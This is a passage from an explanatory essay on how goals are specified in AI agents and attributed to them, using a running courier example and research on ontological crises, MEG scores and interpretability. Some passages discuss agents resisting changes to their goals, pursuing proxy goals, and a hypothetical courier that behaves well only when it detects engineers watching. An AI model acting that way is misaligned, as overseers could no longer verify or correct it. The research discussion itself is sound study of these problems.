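The variable itself can also be too crude. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Byrnes argues that someone who loves the moon wouldn't make herself believe that a paper circle on her ceiling is the moon, because she would judge that plan by her present values and it would do nothing for the real moon. A commenter replies that people accept substitutes like this all the time. For example, people who value harmony in a group may avoid every argument, although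 this makes their conflicts harder to resolve. If someone's concept of the moon is just a white circle overhead, the paper will satisfy it, and she will use the same concept to judge anyone who tries to correct her.

These two claims are compatible. Byrnes's argument shows why an agent would protect whatever its variable represents, and the commenter's examples involve variables that represent the wrong thing. If $z$ responds only to blue paint, the courier could achieve its goal by painting the nearest door, without being deluded about anything.

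### The pointers problem

Hibbard's agent has to learn its model, so its designers can't write the goal in terms of variables they know in advance. They have to give a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and rely on the agent to match it to something in the model it learns. The description may match nothing or several things. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist, and expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work.

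Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that even defining a correct match is hard. Most of what people value, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, consists of latent variables in their own models of the world. People also want these things to actually be a certain way, not just to look that way.

He imagines an AI system that learns someone's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. If the pictures of one world don't reveal a genocide there, she may rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. If she ranks a world lower only when its pictures include news reports of mass graves, the system may conclude that she prefers genocides to go unreported.

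It would be better to use the true state of the world instead of her estimate, but this requires her variables to refer to something in the world. Suppose she wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world could make them happy or unhappy. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, in the environment or in another system's model corresponds to a latent variable in someone's model, and what "corresponds" means.

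An assistant that plans with the person's model will repeat her mistakes about the world, but if it uses a better model, that model may not define the things she values. Asking her to rank the assistant's actions doesn't solve this, because some actions may not fit into her model, just as genetic engineering might not have fitted into the models of premodern people.

Her behaviour can't supply all the missing information either. She may care about the happiness of people her choices will never affect, so her choices can't show how much she cares about them.

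Some variables do have counterparts. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model would recognise trees, because examining one tree gives information about others, which makes the concept useful for prediction.

The designers' model includes a customer who ordered a parcel. The courier's model has the variable $z$ instead, and throughout training the customer is at the junction where $z$ is 1. This match would fail if a customer lived behind a door of another colour, but the courier's model has no variable for such a customer. Until it learns one, it can't represent the designers' goal exactly.

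### When the model changes

An agent that keeps learning may replace the variables that define its goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what its goal now means.

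De Blanc points out that a goal defined only on observations would avoid the crisis, since the set of possible observations stays the same. He rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent may instead manipulate a signal that stands for them.

Instead, he translates the goal. Let $U$ assign a utility to every state in the old model $O_0$. He looks for a function $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model $O_1$ into a probability distribution over old states. The agent can then rate a new state $s$ by the average utility of the old states it maps to:

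$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s' \in O_0} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U(s')$$

To choose $\phi$, he also looks for a function that maps in the other direction, and adjusts both until each model, when translated into the other, matches it as closely as possible in what each action leads to and what the agent will observe in each state.

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor that it believes to be four squares long. The agent can move left or right and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of the search maps each end to the corresponding end, and the middle square of the new corridor to the two middle squares of the old one, with a probability of about one half each. The right end keeps a utility of 1 and the other squares have 0, so the agent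 still goes to the right end.

The translation easily preserves the goal because the agent can recognise the right end in both models. If the goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares, the same translation would give the new third square a utility of about 0.5 and the new fourth square 1. The agent would go to the fourth square, although a person might read the original goal as "stand on the third square" or "stand in the middle".

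De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it takes too much computation for large models. The method also relies only on comparing the models' structure to determine what the goal should become, and the courier example shows why that may not be enough.

### The courier after the repainting

Suppose someone paints the bakery's door at junction 212 blue and the customer's door at junction 640 green. The courier, which is still learning, tries to hand over a parcel at the bakery and fails. Its single variable can't account for this, so its model replaces $z$ with two variables, "painted blue" and "where the customer lives". The old value of 1 belonged to a variable that no longer exists, and the courier could transfer it in either of two ways:

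| House | Value in the old model | If the value goes to the paint | If the value goes to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue door, customer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue door, no customer | Undefined | 1 | 0 |
| Other door, customer | Undefined | 0 | 1 |
| Other door, no customer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Transferring the value to the paint preserves how the courier recognised $z$, while transferring it to the customer preserves $z$'s prediction that a hand-over would succeed. Both transfers fit every reward in training, but they lead to different actions. Suppose the bakery is 8 moves away and the customer is 20. A courier that values the paint will drive to the bakery with its next parcel, even though its model now correctly predicts that nobody there will take it. A courier that values the customer will drive to the customer at junction 640.

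It might also divide the value between the two variables. With equal shares, the bakery scores $0.5 \times 0.99^8$, or about 0.46, and the customer's house about 0.41, so the courier goes to the bakery because it is nearer. The courier goes to the customer's house only if the paint's share is below about 47%.

De Blanc's method wouldn't clearly favour either answer. The blue bakery looks like the old house where $z$ was 1, but hand-overs fail there as they did at the old houses where $z$ was 0. The translation would depend on how much of the model describes the appearance of houses and how much describes the effects of actions. Further rewards could correct the courier's values, since the bakery would never bring any. But if the designers no longer calculate rewards, the result depends on how the courier happens to update its own values.

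### Choosing a goal that the agent already understands

Some researchers propose letting a system learn about the world first and then having people choose its goal from the concepts it has learned. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, calls this selecting goals from learned knowledge. People then don't have to create the right concept through reward, but they still have to find it and make the system act on it.

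In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes to "retarget the search". Engineers would find the agent's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, find its search process, and change the network so that the search aims at that concept. If this works, it removes the inner alignment problem, because the engineers have set the mesa-objective themselves. They still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

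The method assumes that the agent has a general search process with a target that engineers can replace. The Sokoban network may have no such target, since the same numbers represent both its planned pushes and its preferences among them.

Commenters on Wentworth's post also doubt that an efficient search would be so general. The chess engine Stockfish owes much of its speed to heuristics for judging whether a move will win the game. These would be little help if someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replies that a search can use heuristics that work for many goals. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination, even though it ignores the walls. A courier guided by straight-line distance could easily switch to a new target, but one that relied on memorised short cuts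 to blue doors would lose much of its skill.

Wentworth expects such a search to call itself on subproblems, so he says engineers would want to change only the outermost call. If they changed every call, the courier would look for the customer when it needed to find the bridge.

The other assumption is that the agent has a concept close enough to the one people have in mind. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that such a concept may exist but be very fuzzy. If engineers looked for the courier's concept of a customer before the repainting, they would find $z$, which would identify the customer's house correctly in every training episode. Retargeting the search to $z$ would leave the courier's behaviour unchanged. The engineers would first have to give the courier experience of customers behind doors of other colours, so that its model could form a separate variable.

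Byrnes's plan is for a kind of system that doesn't exist yet, which would learn as the brain does and use model-based reinforcement learning. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says a language model produces skilful text almost entirely because a person would write it in similar circumstances. A brain-like system would instead produce it as part of an explicit plan that it wants to carry out.

In such a system, the part that assigns value would be separate from the model by design, so engineers wouldn't have to find a search process that training had created. They would let the system learn a concept such as "human flourishing", find the activity that represents it, and give that activity a very high value.

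The engineers could easily pick the wrong activity. If they identified the concept by playing videos in which people talk about human flourishing, they might find the representation of somebody saying those words. In *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2025, Byrnes says the plan has severe issues that may or may not be solvable. One of his main concerns is that the system would keep learning after engineers planted a desire, meet new options and extend its old concepts to them. This could cause an ontological crisis in which the engineers could not control how the old value carries over.

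People can give a language-model agent a goal by writing it down. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues that such agents are safer because they store their goals in a form that people can read, and because their beliefs and desires predict their behaviour. This argument assumes that the agent acts on the written goal and understands it as its users do. Someone who reads "take this to the customer" in the agent's instructions can't tell from the words alone which variable in the agent's model they refer to.

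### Agents that reason about their goals

A language-model agent can also change its interpretation of a written goal by thinking about it. Herd discusses this in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, using an imaginary future agent called SuperClaude that reasons at length about complex tasks. He expects such an agent to think about its own goals too, and says long chains of reasoning are likely to take it far outside the situations covered by its training. He considers the agent's conclusions very hard to predict, and they could affect everything it does later if it has even a limited long-term memory.

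Suppose a language-model courier is told to take parcels to "the customer", and it learns that the person who ordered a parcel has moved away. It might decide that the customer is whoever placed the order, or whoever now lives at the address, and record that decision in its notes. If the courier had a 1% chance of adopting a new reading on each delivery and never revised its notes, it would have a 63% chance of adopting one within 100 deliveries. Without the notes, any new reading would last for only one delivery. The new reading could be closer to what the designers wanted than the old one.

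Colleagues who read a draft of Herd's post found it unintuitive. In the comments, Herd replies that he knows of no mechanism that would stop an agent from reasoning about its goals, and compares expecting one to assuming that an employee will never think about anything beyond the task at hand. This suggests that agents will do some reasoning about their goals, but it doesn't show how often that reasoning would change what they do. Herd says that experiments on current models can address some of these questions.

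Memory is another point of disagreement. A commenter on a related post, *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, notes that language models' weights stay fixed after training and argues that what the models learn within a single context is too weak to matter much. If so, most conclusions a model reached about goals would disappear when a task ended. But the commenter also thinks the lack of lasting memory is probably the only thing preventing AI systems from doing a remote worker's whole job, which would give developers a strong incentive to add it.

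An agent might also resist changes to its goals. Hibbard proves that, under some common assumptions, agents that can modify their own utility functions will choose not to. A commenter on Byrnes's plan also suggests that an AI system might act to keep its present behaviour from drifting. But an agent can resist a change to its goal only if it recognises it as one. If a courier concluded that "the customer" always meant the person at the address, it would think it had corrected a mistake about the world and would have no reason to resist.

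## Attributing goals from behaviour

If a courier adopts a new interpretation of "the customer" and tells nobody, its designers may have to infer its goal from its deliveries alone. People often ascribe goals to animals, machines and one another based on behaviour. Dennett's intentional stance, first proposed in 1971, is an account of this practice. On this account, a system has a goal to the extent that ascribing the goal helps to predict what the system does.

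### Three ways to predict a courier

*Would the Trees Dim the Lights?* (2023) summarises Dennett's three stances for predicting a system's behaviour. In the physical stance, an observer bases her predictions on the system's physical structure. In the design stance, she relies on how the system is meant to work; for example, she expects a car to slow down when the driver presses the brake. In the intentional stance, she ascribes beliefs and desires to the system and expects it to act on them, without needing to know its structure or design.

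An observer taking the physical stance would need a copy of the courier's weights and would have to carry out every multiplication in the network to predict the courier's next turn. If she takes the intentional stance, she assumes that the courier wants to reach the customer and knows the streets, and she can then predict most of the route from an ordinary street map. The same assumption predicts the route of the courier with the table of turns, so by Dennett's criterion that courier has the goal too.

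In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) judge the intentional stance by whether it predicts better than the physical stance. With a large network it can easily do so, because nobody can follow the physical description. The forum post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* points out that people explained living things by an intelligent designer until the theory of natural selection gave them far more detailed predictions. A goal may be the best description available because it is accurate, or only because the observer knows so little else about the system. The observer can find out which by checking how often the predictions come true.

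### A goal for every behaviour

A courier that drives in circles all day behaves exactly as it would if its goal were to drive in those circles. The triviality problem is that if goals like this count, every behaviour has a goal.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give a precise version. They describe a system's goal and beliefs together as an imagined environment that responds to the system's actions and produces a success signal the system cannot see. A policy is optimal if it maximises the probability of succeeding at least once. They prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one in some imagined environment. For the circling courier, one such environment makes success permanently impossible once the courier leaves its circle. A policy that acts at random can't be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic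 policies that would do just as well.

One solution is to restrict what a goal can be about. If goals can only concern where parcels end up, and not which turns the courier takes, no goal can still explain the circling courier's route.

Another way to avoid trivial goals is to penalise complicated ones. By the earlier estimate, a trivial goal that explains every turn an ordinary courier makes takes about 2 million bits to write down, which is as long as the table of the courier's behaviour. The goal "take the shortest route to the customer" takes about 45,000 bits.

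The remaining option is to test the system in new situations. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One searches for the best move and the other looks it up in a table. If someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly and the table plays terribly. "It is trying to win" correctly predicts only the first program's behaviour under the new rules. Closing a street distinguishes the courier that plans from the courier that uses a table in the same way. The post concedes that it has no general rule for which goals should count.

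### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an "agent" or a "device", based only on its behaviour. They describe a device by the output it gives for each input, and an agent by the function it optimises. They tried this on the movements of an object in a small grid world. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the method gives simpler goals a higher prior probability and assumes that an agent takes the best action except for an occasional random one.

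As a simplified example, suppose the observer has a street map, and each bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior probability. Singling out "reach the customer" among about a million possible goals takes 20 bits, so the agent hypothesis starts at a disadvantage of about a million to one. The device hypothesis is a table of unrelated entries, so in a new situation it assigns each of the four exits a probability of 25%. The agent hypothesis assigns 90% to the best exit. Each time the courier takes the best exit in a new situation, the odds shift towards the agent hypothesis by a factor of 3.6, and after 11 such turns it is the more probable one.

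McGregor and colleagues see their theorem as a challenge to this approach, because it shows that no special kind of behaviour distinguishes agents. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), doubts that anyone can tell agents from non-agents from behaviour, even in principle. But Orseau and colleagues compare how well two descriptions do, and a trivial goal gains no advantage because it is as long as the device it describes. The drawback is that the answer depends on the prior, which is why they call the probability subjective. The comparison will also classify a courier with a table as an agent.

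### Why inverse reinforcement learning has many answers

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an agent's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. It usually assumes that the observer knows the environment. If the agent's policy $\pi$ is optimal, then in every state $s$ the action it takes must be worth at least as much as any alternative $a$:

$$Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q^\pi(s,a)$$

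Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted return from taking action $a$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Behaviour therefore supplies a list of inequalities, and many rewards satisfy them all. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published early algorithms for the problem in 2000, noted that a reward of 0 everywhere always satisfies them, since every action is then equally good. The courier makes the same choices if we double its reward, or if we move the reward from the customer to the blue door and the two are always together. A penalty for driving through the ford is also consistent with the courier's behaviour if no short route has ever led through it.

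Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied in 2016 how much an observer can learn by watching the same agent in several environments. Each new environment adds inequalities that the reward must satisfy. Suppose the designers build a town where the courier can reach the customer in 20 moves through the ford or in 40 over a bridge. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery is worth about 0.82 by the ford and 0.67 by the bridge. If the courier takes the bridge, the ford must carry a penalty worth at least 0.15. Towns with bridges at other distances would narrow down the size of the penalty. The observer cannot learn the scale of the reward from any set of towns, because doubling all rewards leaves every choice the same.

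The problem is harder if the observer doesn't know what the agent believes. The drone that leaves a pizza on the highway may have the wrong goal or the wrong map. An agent's beliefs can be hard to infer even when it acts sensibly. Suppose the courier throws a parcel at a dark balcony and can't see whether it landed there, but correctly estimates a 90% chance that it did. If its only goal is to get the parcel there once, it should search the pavement below, because what it does next matters only if it missed. An observer might conclude that the courier believes it missed. McGregor and colleagues describe a case with the same structure, in which an optimal agent ignores a possibility that has a 90% chance of being true, because in that case it has already succeeded.

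### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2023), defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Suppose the designers rewire the simulator so that the command "north" at junction 412 takes the courier south. A courier that would change its command is responding to the consequences of its actions. A stone rolling downhill is not an agent by this definition, because it would take the same path whatever lay at the bottom.

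To detect agents, Kenton and colleagues use a causal model with extra "mechanism" variables, which determine how each ordinary variable depends on the others. They look for decisions whose rule depends on the mechanisms that govern their effects. MacDermott and colleagues, who include two members of that team, object that nothing in the method defines which variables are mechanisms. They show that the method finds an agent when a situation is modelled with mechanism variables, but not when the same situation is modelled without them. The method also gives only a yes-or-no answer about whether an agent is present.

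Whether the courier with a table would adapt depends on how much time the test allows. With frozen weights it would keep giving the old command, but if the designers retrained it in the rewired town, its new table would suit the new effects. The test's strength is that it examines behaviour under changed conditions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such changes could separate true goals, which continue to predict behaviour, from spurious ones that fit only the original conditions.

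### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that is a matter of degree, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is high if the hypothesis that a system is optimising a utility function $U$ predicts the system's decisions much better than chance:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

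Each $D$ is a decision with $|D|$ options, and $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system can take into account when it makes the decision. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, the set $\Pi_U$ contains the most random policy that achieves it. The set therefore includes policies that pursue $U$ badly as well as ones that pursue it perfectly, and using the most random policies keeps other assumptions about behaviour to a minimum. For a single decision, these policies choose option $d$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d]}$, where $\beta$ represents competence. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the best option becomes almost certain.

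Suppose the courier chooses between two turns and, 90% of the time, takes the one that leads to the customer. The policy in $\Pi_U$ that best predicts the courier also takes that turn 90% of the time. Its average log probability is $0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1$, or about −0.33, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The courier's MEG is the difference, about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A courier that always takes the correct turn has the maximum MEG, 0.69, and one that takes it 60% of the time has an MEG of only 0.02.

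Rescaling $U$ doesn't change the score, and the score is 0 for any utility that the system's decisions can't affect. A system also scores as high for avoiding something as for pursuing it. A courier that takes the wrong turn 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because its performance is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems a negative score.

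An observer with no goal in mind can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest MEG. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a grid world where an agent must reach a goal and avoid a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and computed an optimal policy each time. Measured against the actual reward, the score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when they used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility, the policy for the four-square goal scored about 35. That policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal of only those squares predicted its behaviour better. The search can also miss the best utility. With one goal square, it found a score of 34.3, below the 37.8 for the actual reward.

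A theorem in the same paper limits how well MEG can distinguish means from ends. Suppose the courier's turns affect the reward counter only by changing where the parcel is in relation to the customer. Then the courier's MEG score for goals about the positions of parcel and customer is at least as high as its score for goals about the counter. A courier that delivers only to raise the counter can therefore have a high score for delivery.

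MEG deals with the triviality problem by restricting which goals count, so its scores depend heavily on that choice. If the goals may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. So MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. Leaving out the variable that the system pursues makes the score misleadingly low.

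### Separating the customer from the door

In the training town, the courier scores 0.37 for both "reach the customer" and "reach the blue door". The two utility functions assign the same value to every outcome there, so training did not separate them and further observation in that town will not either.

Now suppose the designers put the customer behind a green door at the end of one street and a blue door at the end of the other. In 10 trips, the courier goes to the blue door 8 times. If it goes where its goal lies 90% of the time, the two hypotheses give these trips the following likelihoods:

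$$\frac{P(\text{trips} \mid \text{door})}{P(\text{trips} \mid \text{customer})} = \frac{0.9^8 \times 0.1^2}{0.1^8 \times 0.9^2} = 9^6 \approx 531{,}000$$

Each trip to the blue door multiplies the odds that the courier's goal is the door rather than the customer by 9, and each trip to the customer divides them by 9. This assumes that the trips are independent, that the error rate is 10% for both goals, and that the courier knows where the customer is. If it had misread its list, it could be going to the blue door to find the customer.

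The calculation compares only two hypotheses. A courier that is drawn to both the door and the customer, and goes to the door 80% of the time, would make these 10 trips about 1.6 times as probable as a courier that wants only the door and errs 10% of the time. The 10 trips therefore can't distinguish a mixed goal from a single goal pursued with occasional errors, but they do make it very unlikely that the courier wants only the customer and occasionally errs.

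Standard MEG doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. With only two streets, going to the door means avoiding the customer, so a courier that goes to the door 80% of the time scores 0.19 for both reaching the door and reaching the customer. The signed version would give 0.19 for the door and −0.19 for the customer.

### Allowing for what the system can do

A low score can reflect a lack of skill. A courier that takes the right turn 60% of the time may have a bad map, or it may make little use of a good one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a system with the best that its own capabilities allow:

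$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

$R_\pi$ is the system's return on a task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return from random actions, and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is the return the system would get if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means the system fully uses its capabilities, even if it does the task badly.

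Researchers tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 on tasks with up to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them any number of times, with an error of about 10% each time. To estimate the model's capability, the researchers asked it separately for the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well.

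Two blocks picked at random from a set of five make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's measuring errors would limit it to 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. The model then gains 1.5 cm over random choice, out of the 2 cm it could gain given its measuring errors, so its goal-directedness is $1.5/2$, or 0.75.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness; Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

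Everitt and colleagues tested whether models fell short on the larger tasks because the text was longer. Gemini models generally did better when they went through the same steps one at a time, in an equally long conversation, than on the full task, so length was not the main cause. But the method assumes that a model makes full use of its abilities on the small tasks. It also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may take fewer measurements because it is pursuing brevity, and its low score on the tower task would then reflect another goal. The eight models tested are also now old, and the researchers excluded reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies.

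### Predicting behaviour somewhere new

An observer who has identified the courier's goal still can't necessarily predict its behaviour in a new town, because she doesn't know what it believes about the town. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much this limits prediction. They assume that an agent chooses the best action according to its internal causal model, and that this model is right about the effects of the agent's actions in the conditions where people have observed the agent. The observer sees those conditions, the agent's choices and the results.

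In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that raises a blood-pressure variable to 1. The variable was already 1 in two fifths of the original patients, but the data don't determine what the drug would do to the rest. Two different internal models fit the data perfectly. In one, the second treatment works for 80% of the new patients and the first for 20%. In the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. Nobody can tell from the system's past behaviour which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

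Sometimes an observer can rule out a choice. Suppose deliveries either succeed or fail, and the engineers make it rain in the courier's town every day. In the simplest form of the theorem, with no other information for the agent to act on, the observer can be sure that the courier won't take the riverside road if

$$P_{\text{high street}}(\text{rain, success}) + P_{\text{riverside}}(\text{rain, failure}) > 1$$

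If the high street works on 95% of naturally wet days and the riverside road fails on 90% of them, the left side is 1.85 times the share of wet days. The observer can rule out the riverside road if more than about 54% of days were wet. With fewer wet days, the observer can't rule it out this way, because too much depends on what the courier believes would happen if it rained on days that would otherwise have been dry.

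Observing the agent under several sets of conditions makes the predictions more precise. If the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any choice. A proxy goal adds to the uncertainty, since the agent may be maximising something other than the measured utility. In the medical example, Bellot and colleagues calculate the smallest advantage that the second treatment could have over the first in the system's view. This lower bound is −0.4 if the system pursues the measured outcome, −0.64 if it pursues a proxy that agrees with at least 90% of the measured successes, and −1, the lowest possible value, if nothing is assumed about the proxy.

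These limits allow for every internal model that fits the data, however strange. An observer who knows more about a particular agent, such as which hidden causes it takes into account, can predict more, but evidence for that knowledge has to come from outside the recorded behaviour.

### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a system fits the formal model chosen for it. They base this conclusion partly on problems with behavioural measures like MEG.

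Rajcic and Søgaard begin with goals that the agent can't influence. If a mouse is searching a grid that contains no cheese, or will fall into a black hole whichever way it runs, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. They conclude that the definition makes an agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. But MEG gives a score of 0 in these cases, as they partly acknowledge, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't imply that there is no goal. To find out whether the mouse likes cheese, an observer has to put some within reach. Rajcic and Søgaard think the measure of Everitt and colleagues might handle such cases better, but it is undefined here because it divides 0 by 0.

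A more serious difficulty is deciding how specific the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can always narrow a goal by adding a condition, and the narrower goal may fit the same behaviour. This happened in the cliff experiment, where a goal made up of only the nearest squares fitted better than the reward that the policy was optimal for. A test can distinguish any two goals that would lead to different actions in some situation, as the green door distinguished the customer from the blue door as possible goals. But one test can't distinguish all the candidates, and goals that would always lead to the same actions remain equally good descriptions.

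Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these measures treat the rest of the world as if it didn't respond to the agent. They imagine two mice that watch each other and choose at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which the method can't handle. Methods from game theory can, but their computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer can avoid the loop by modelling each mouse as responding only to the other's previous move, and can treat the second mouse's habits as part of the first one's surroundings. The score is then valid only until those habits change, which could soon happen if the mice keep learning from each other.

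The best reply to the general claim is that a quantity can depend on a choice of framework without depending on anyone's opinion. A train's speed relative to the track differs from its speed relative to another train, but people who agree on the reference will measure the same speed. Likewise, observers who agree on the town, the decisions and the candidate goals will all calculate a MEG of 0.37 for the courier. The goals they ascribe also imply predictions that can fail. Anyone who said that the courier was after the customer would have mispredicted 8 trips out of 10.

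Accepting this reply means giving up the idea that behaviour alone reveals one true goal. McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength of their approach that several ascriptions can fit the same system. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. But they reject reading a score as the amount of some property inside the system. They are right about this, because the courier with the table and the courier that plans can have the same score.

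Relying on behaviour becomes riskier when the system can recognise a test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour is a weaker sign of alignment in more capable systems, because a system with a different objective may find it useful to behave well. For example, a courier that wants to reach blue doors might go to the customer whenever it detects that engineers are watching. In every test it recognised, it would make the same trips as a courier that wants to reach the customer, so observing more of those tests would not help engineers tell which goal a courier has.

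## Attributing goals from internal structure

Engineers who suspect that the courier goes to customers only while it is being watched can examine its network instead of running more tests. They are then relying on a realist account of goals rather than Dennett's. On the realist account, a system has a goal if some state inside it represents an outcome and guides its choices towards that outcome. If assuming the goal predicts the system's behaviour well, that is evidence that the system has the goal, but it isn't what having the goal consists of.

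*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) revisits two versions, both from the 1970s, of the problem of attributing beliefs and desires to people. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work them out from behaviour alone. David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use every physical fact about the person, including facts about the brain. Lewis said this was not a real-life task, because nobody has all those facts. But researchers do have nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network, since they can read its weights, record its activations and run it again under different conditions.

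### Three tests for a represented goal

The weakest evidence for such a state is that a probe can decode the outcome from the network's activations. A probe might decode the customer's junction from the courier's network, but it might also decode the bakery's, since both are on the list the courier receives.

The evidence for a goal is stronger if the agent also acts sensibly given its decoded beliefs, even where these are false. Suppose the courier's decoded map shows a closed street as open, and the courier drives into that street on its way to the customer at junction 640. A measure based only on behaviour would count this as a failure to pursue the customer. An observer who can read the map would count it as evidence that the courier is trying to reach the customer, because the street is on the shortest route the map shows.

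The strongest evidence comes from a causal intervention. If engineers change the stored junction from 640 to 212 and the courier drives to 212, the state they changed was guiding the courier.

Even this doesn't isolate the goal, because after the edit the courier may still be looking for the customer, with the wrong address. To show that they had changed its goal, the engineers would have to make it drive to the bakery while its map still placed the customer at 640. A courier with a table of turns would pass the easier test if it used the stored junction to find the right row, but it would fail this harder one because nothing in it represents what the junction is for.

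### Steering a network through a maze

An early attempt at such an intervention used one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always near the upper right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first studied its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divided. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers could predict which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. Even after controlling for the number of steps, they found that the network was more likely to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance was short. They concluded that the network had several goals and that its surroundings determined which one it pursued.

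About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels appeared to track the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

They then set a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value, at a chosen point in one cheese channel. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is close to the test that the Sokoban studies left out, in which researchers would move only the signal that marks a target. But the edit controlled the network only partly. It was hard to steer the network towards places far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese also worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts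 of the network must also respond to cheese.

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as "retargetable", but their edits may have changed a belief rather than a goal. The network behaved as if the cheese were somewhere else, as a cheese-seeker with false information would. In another experiment, they subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. The network then sought cheese less, but often this had the same effect as preventing it from perceiving the cheese. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more, as a stronger desire should have done. The experiments establish that the network uses information about the cheese's location, but they don't identify a separate part that makes reaching the cheese a goal.

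### A language model's map of a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies all three tests to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received each grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal, and chose one step at a time. The grids had 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on each side and six densities of obstacles, from an open floor to a maze without loops. The researchers made 10 grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model 10 times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs.

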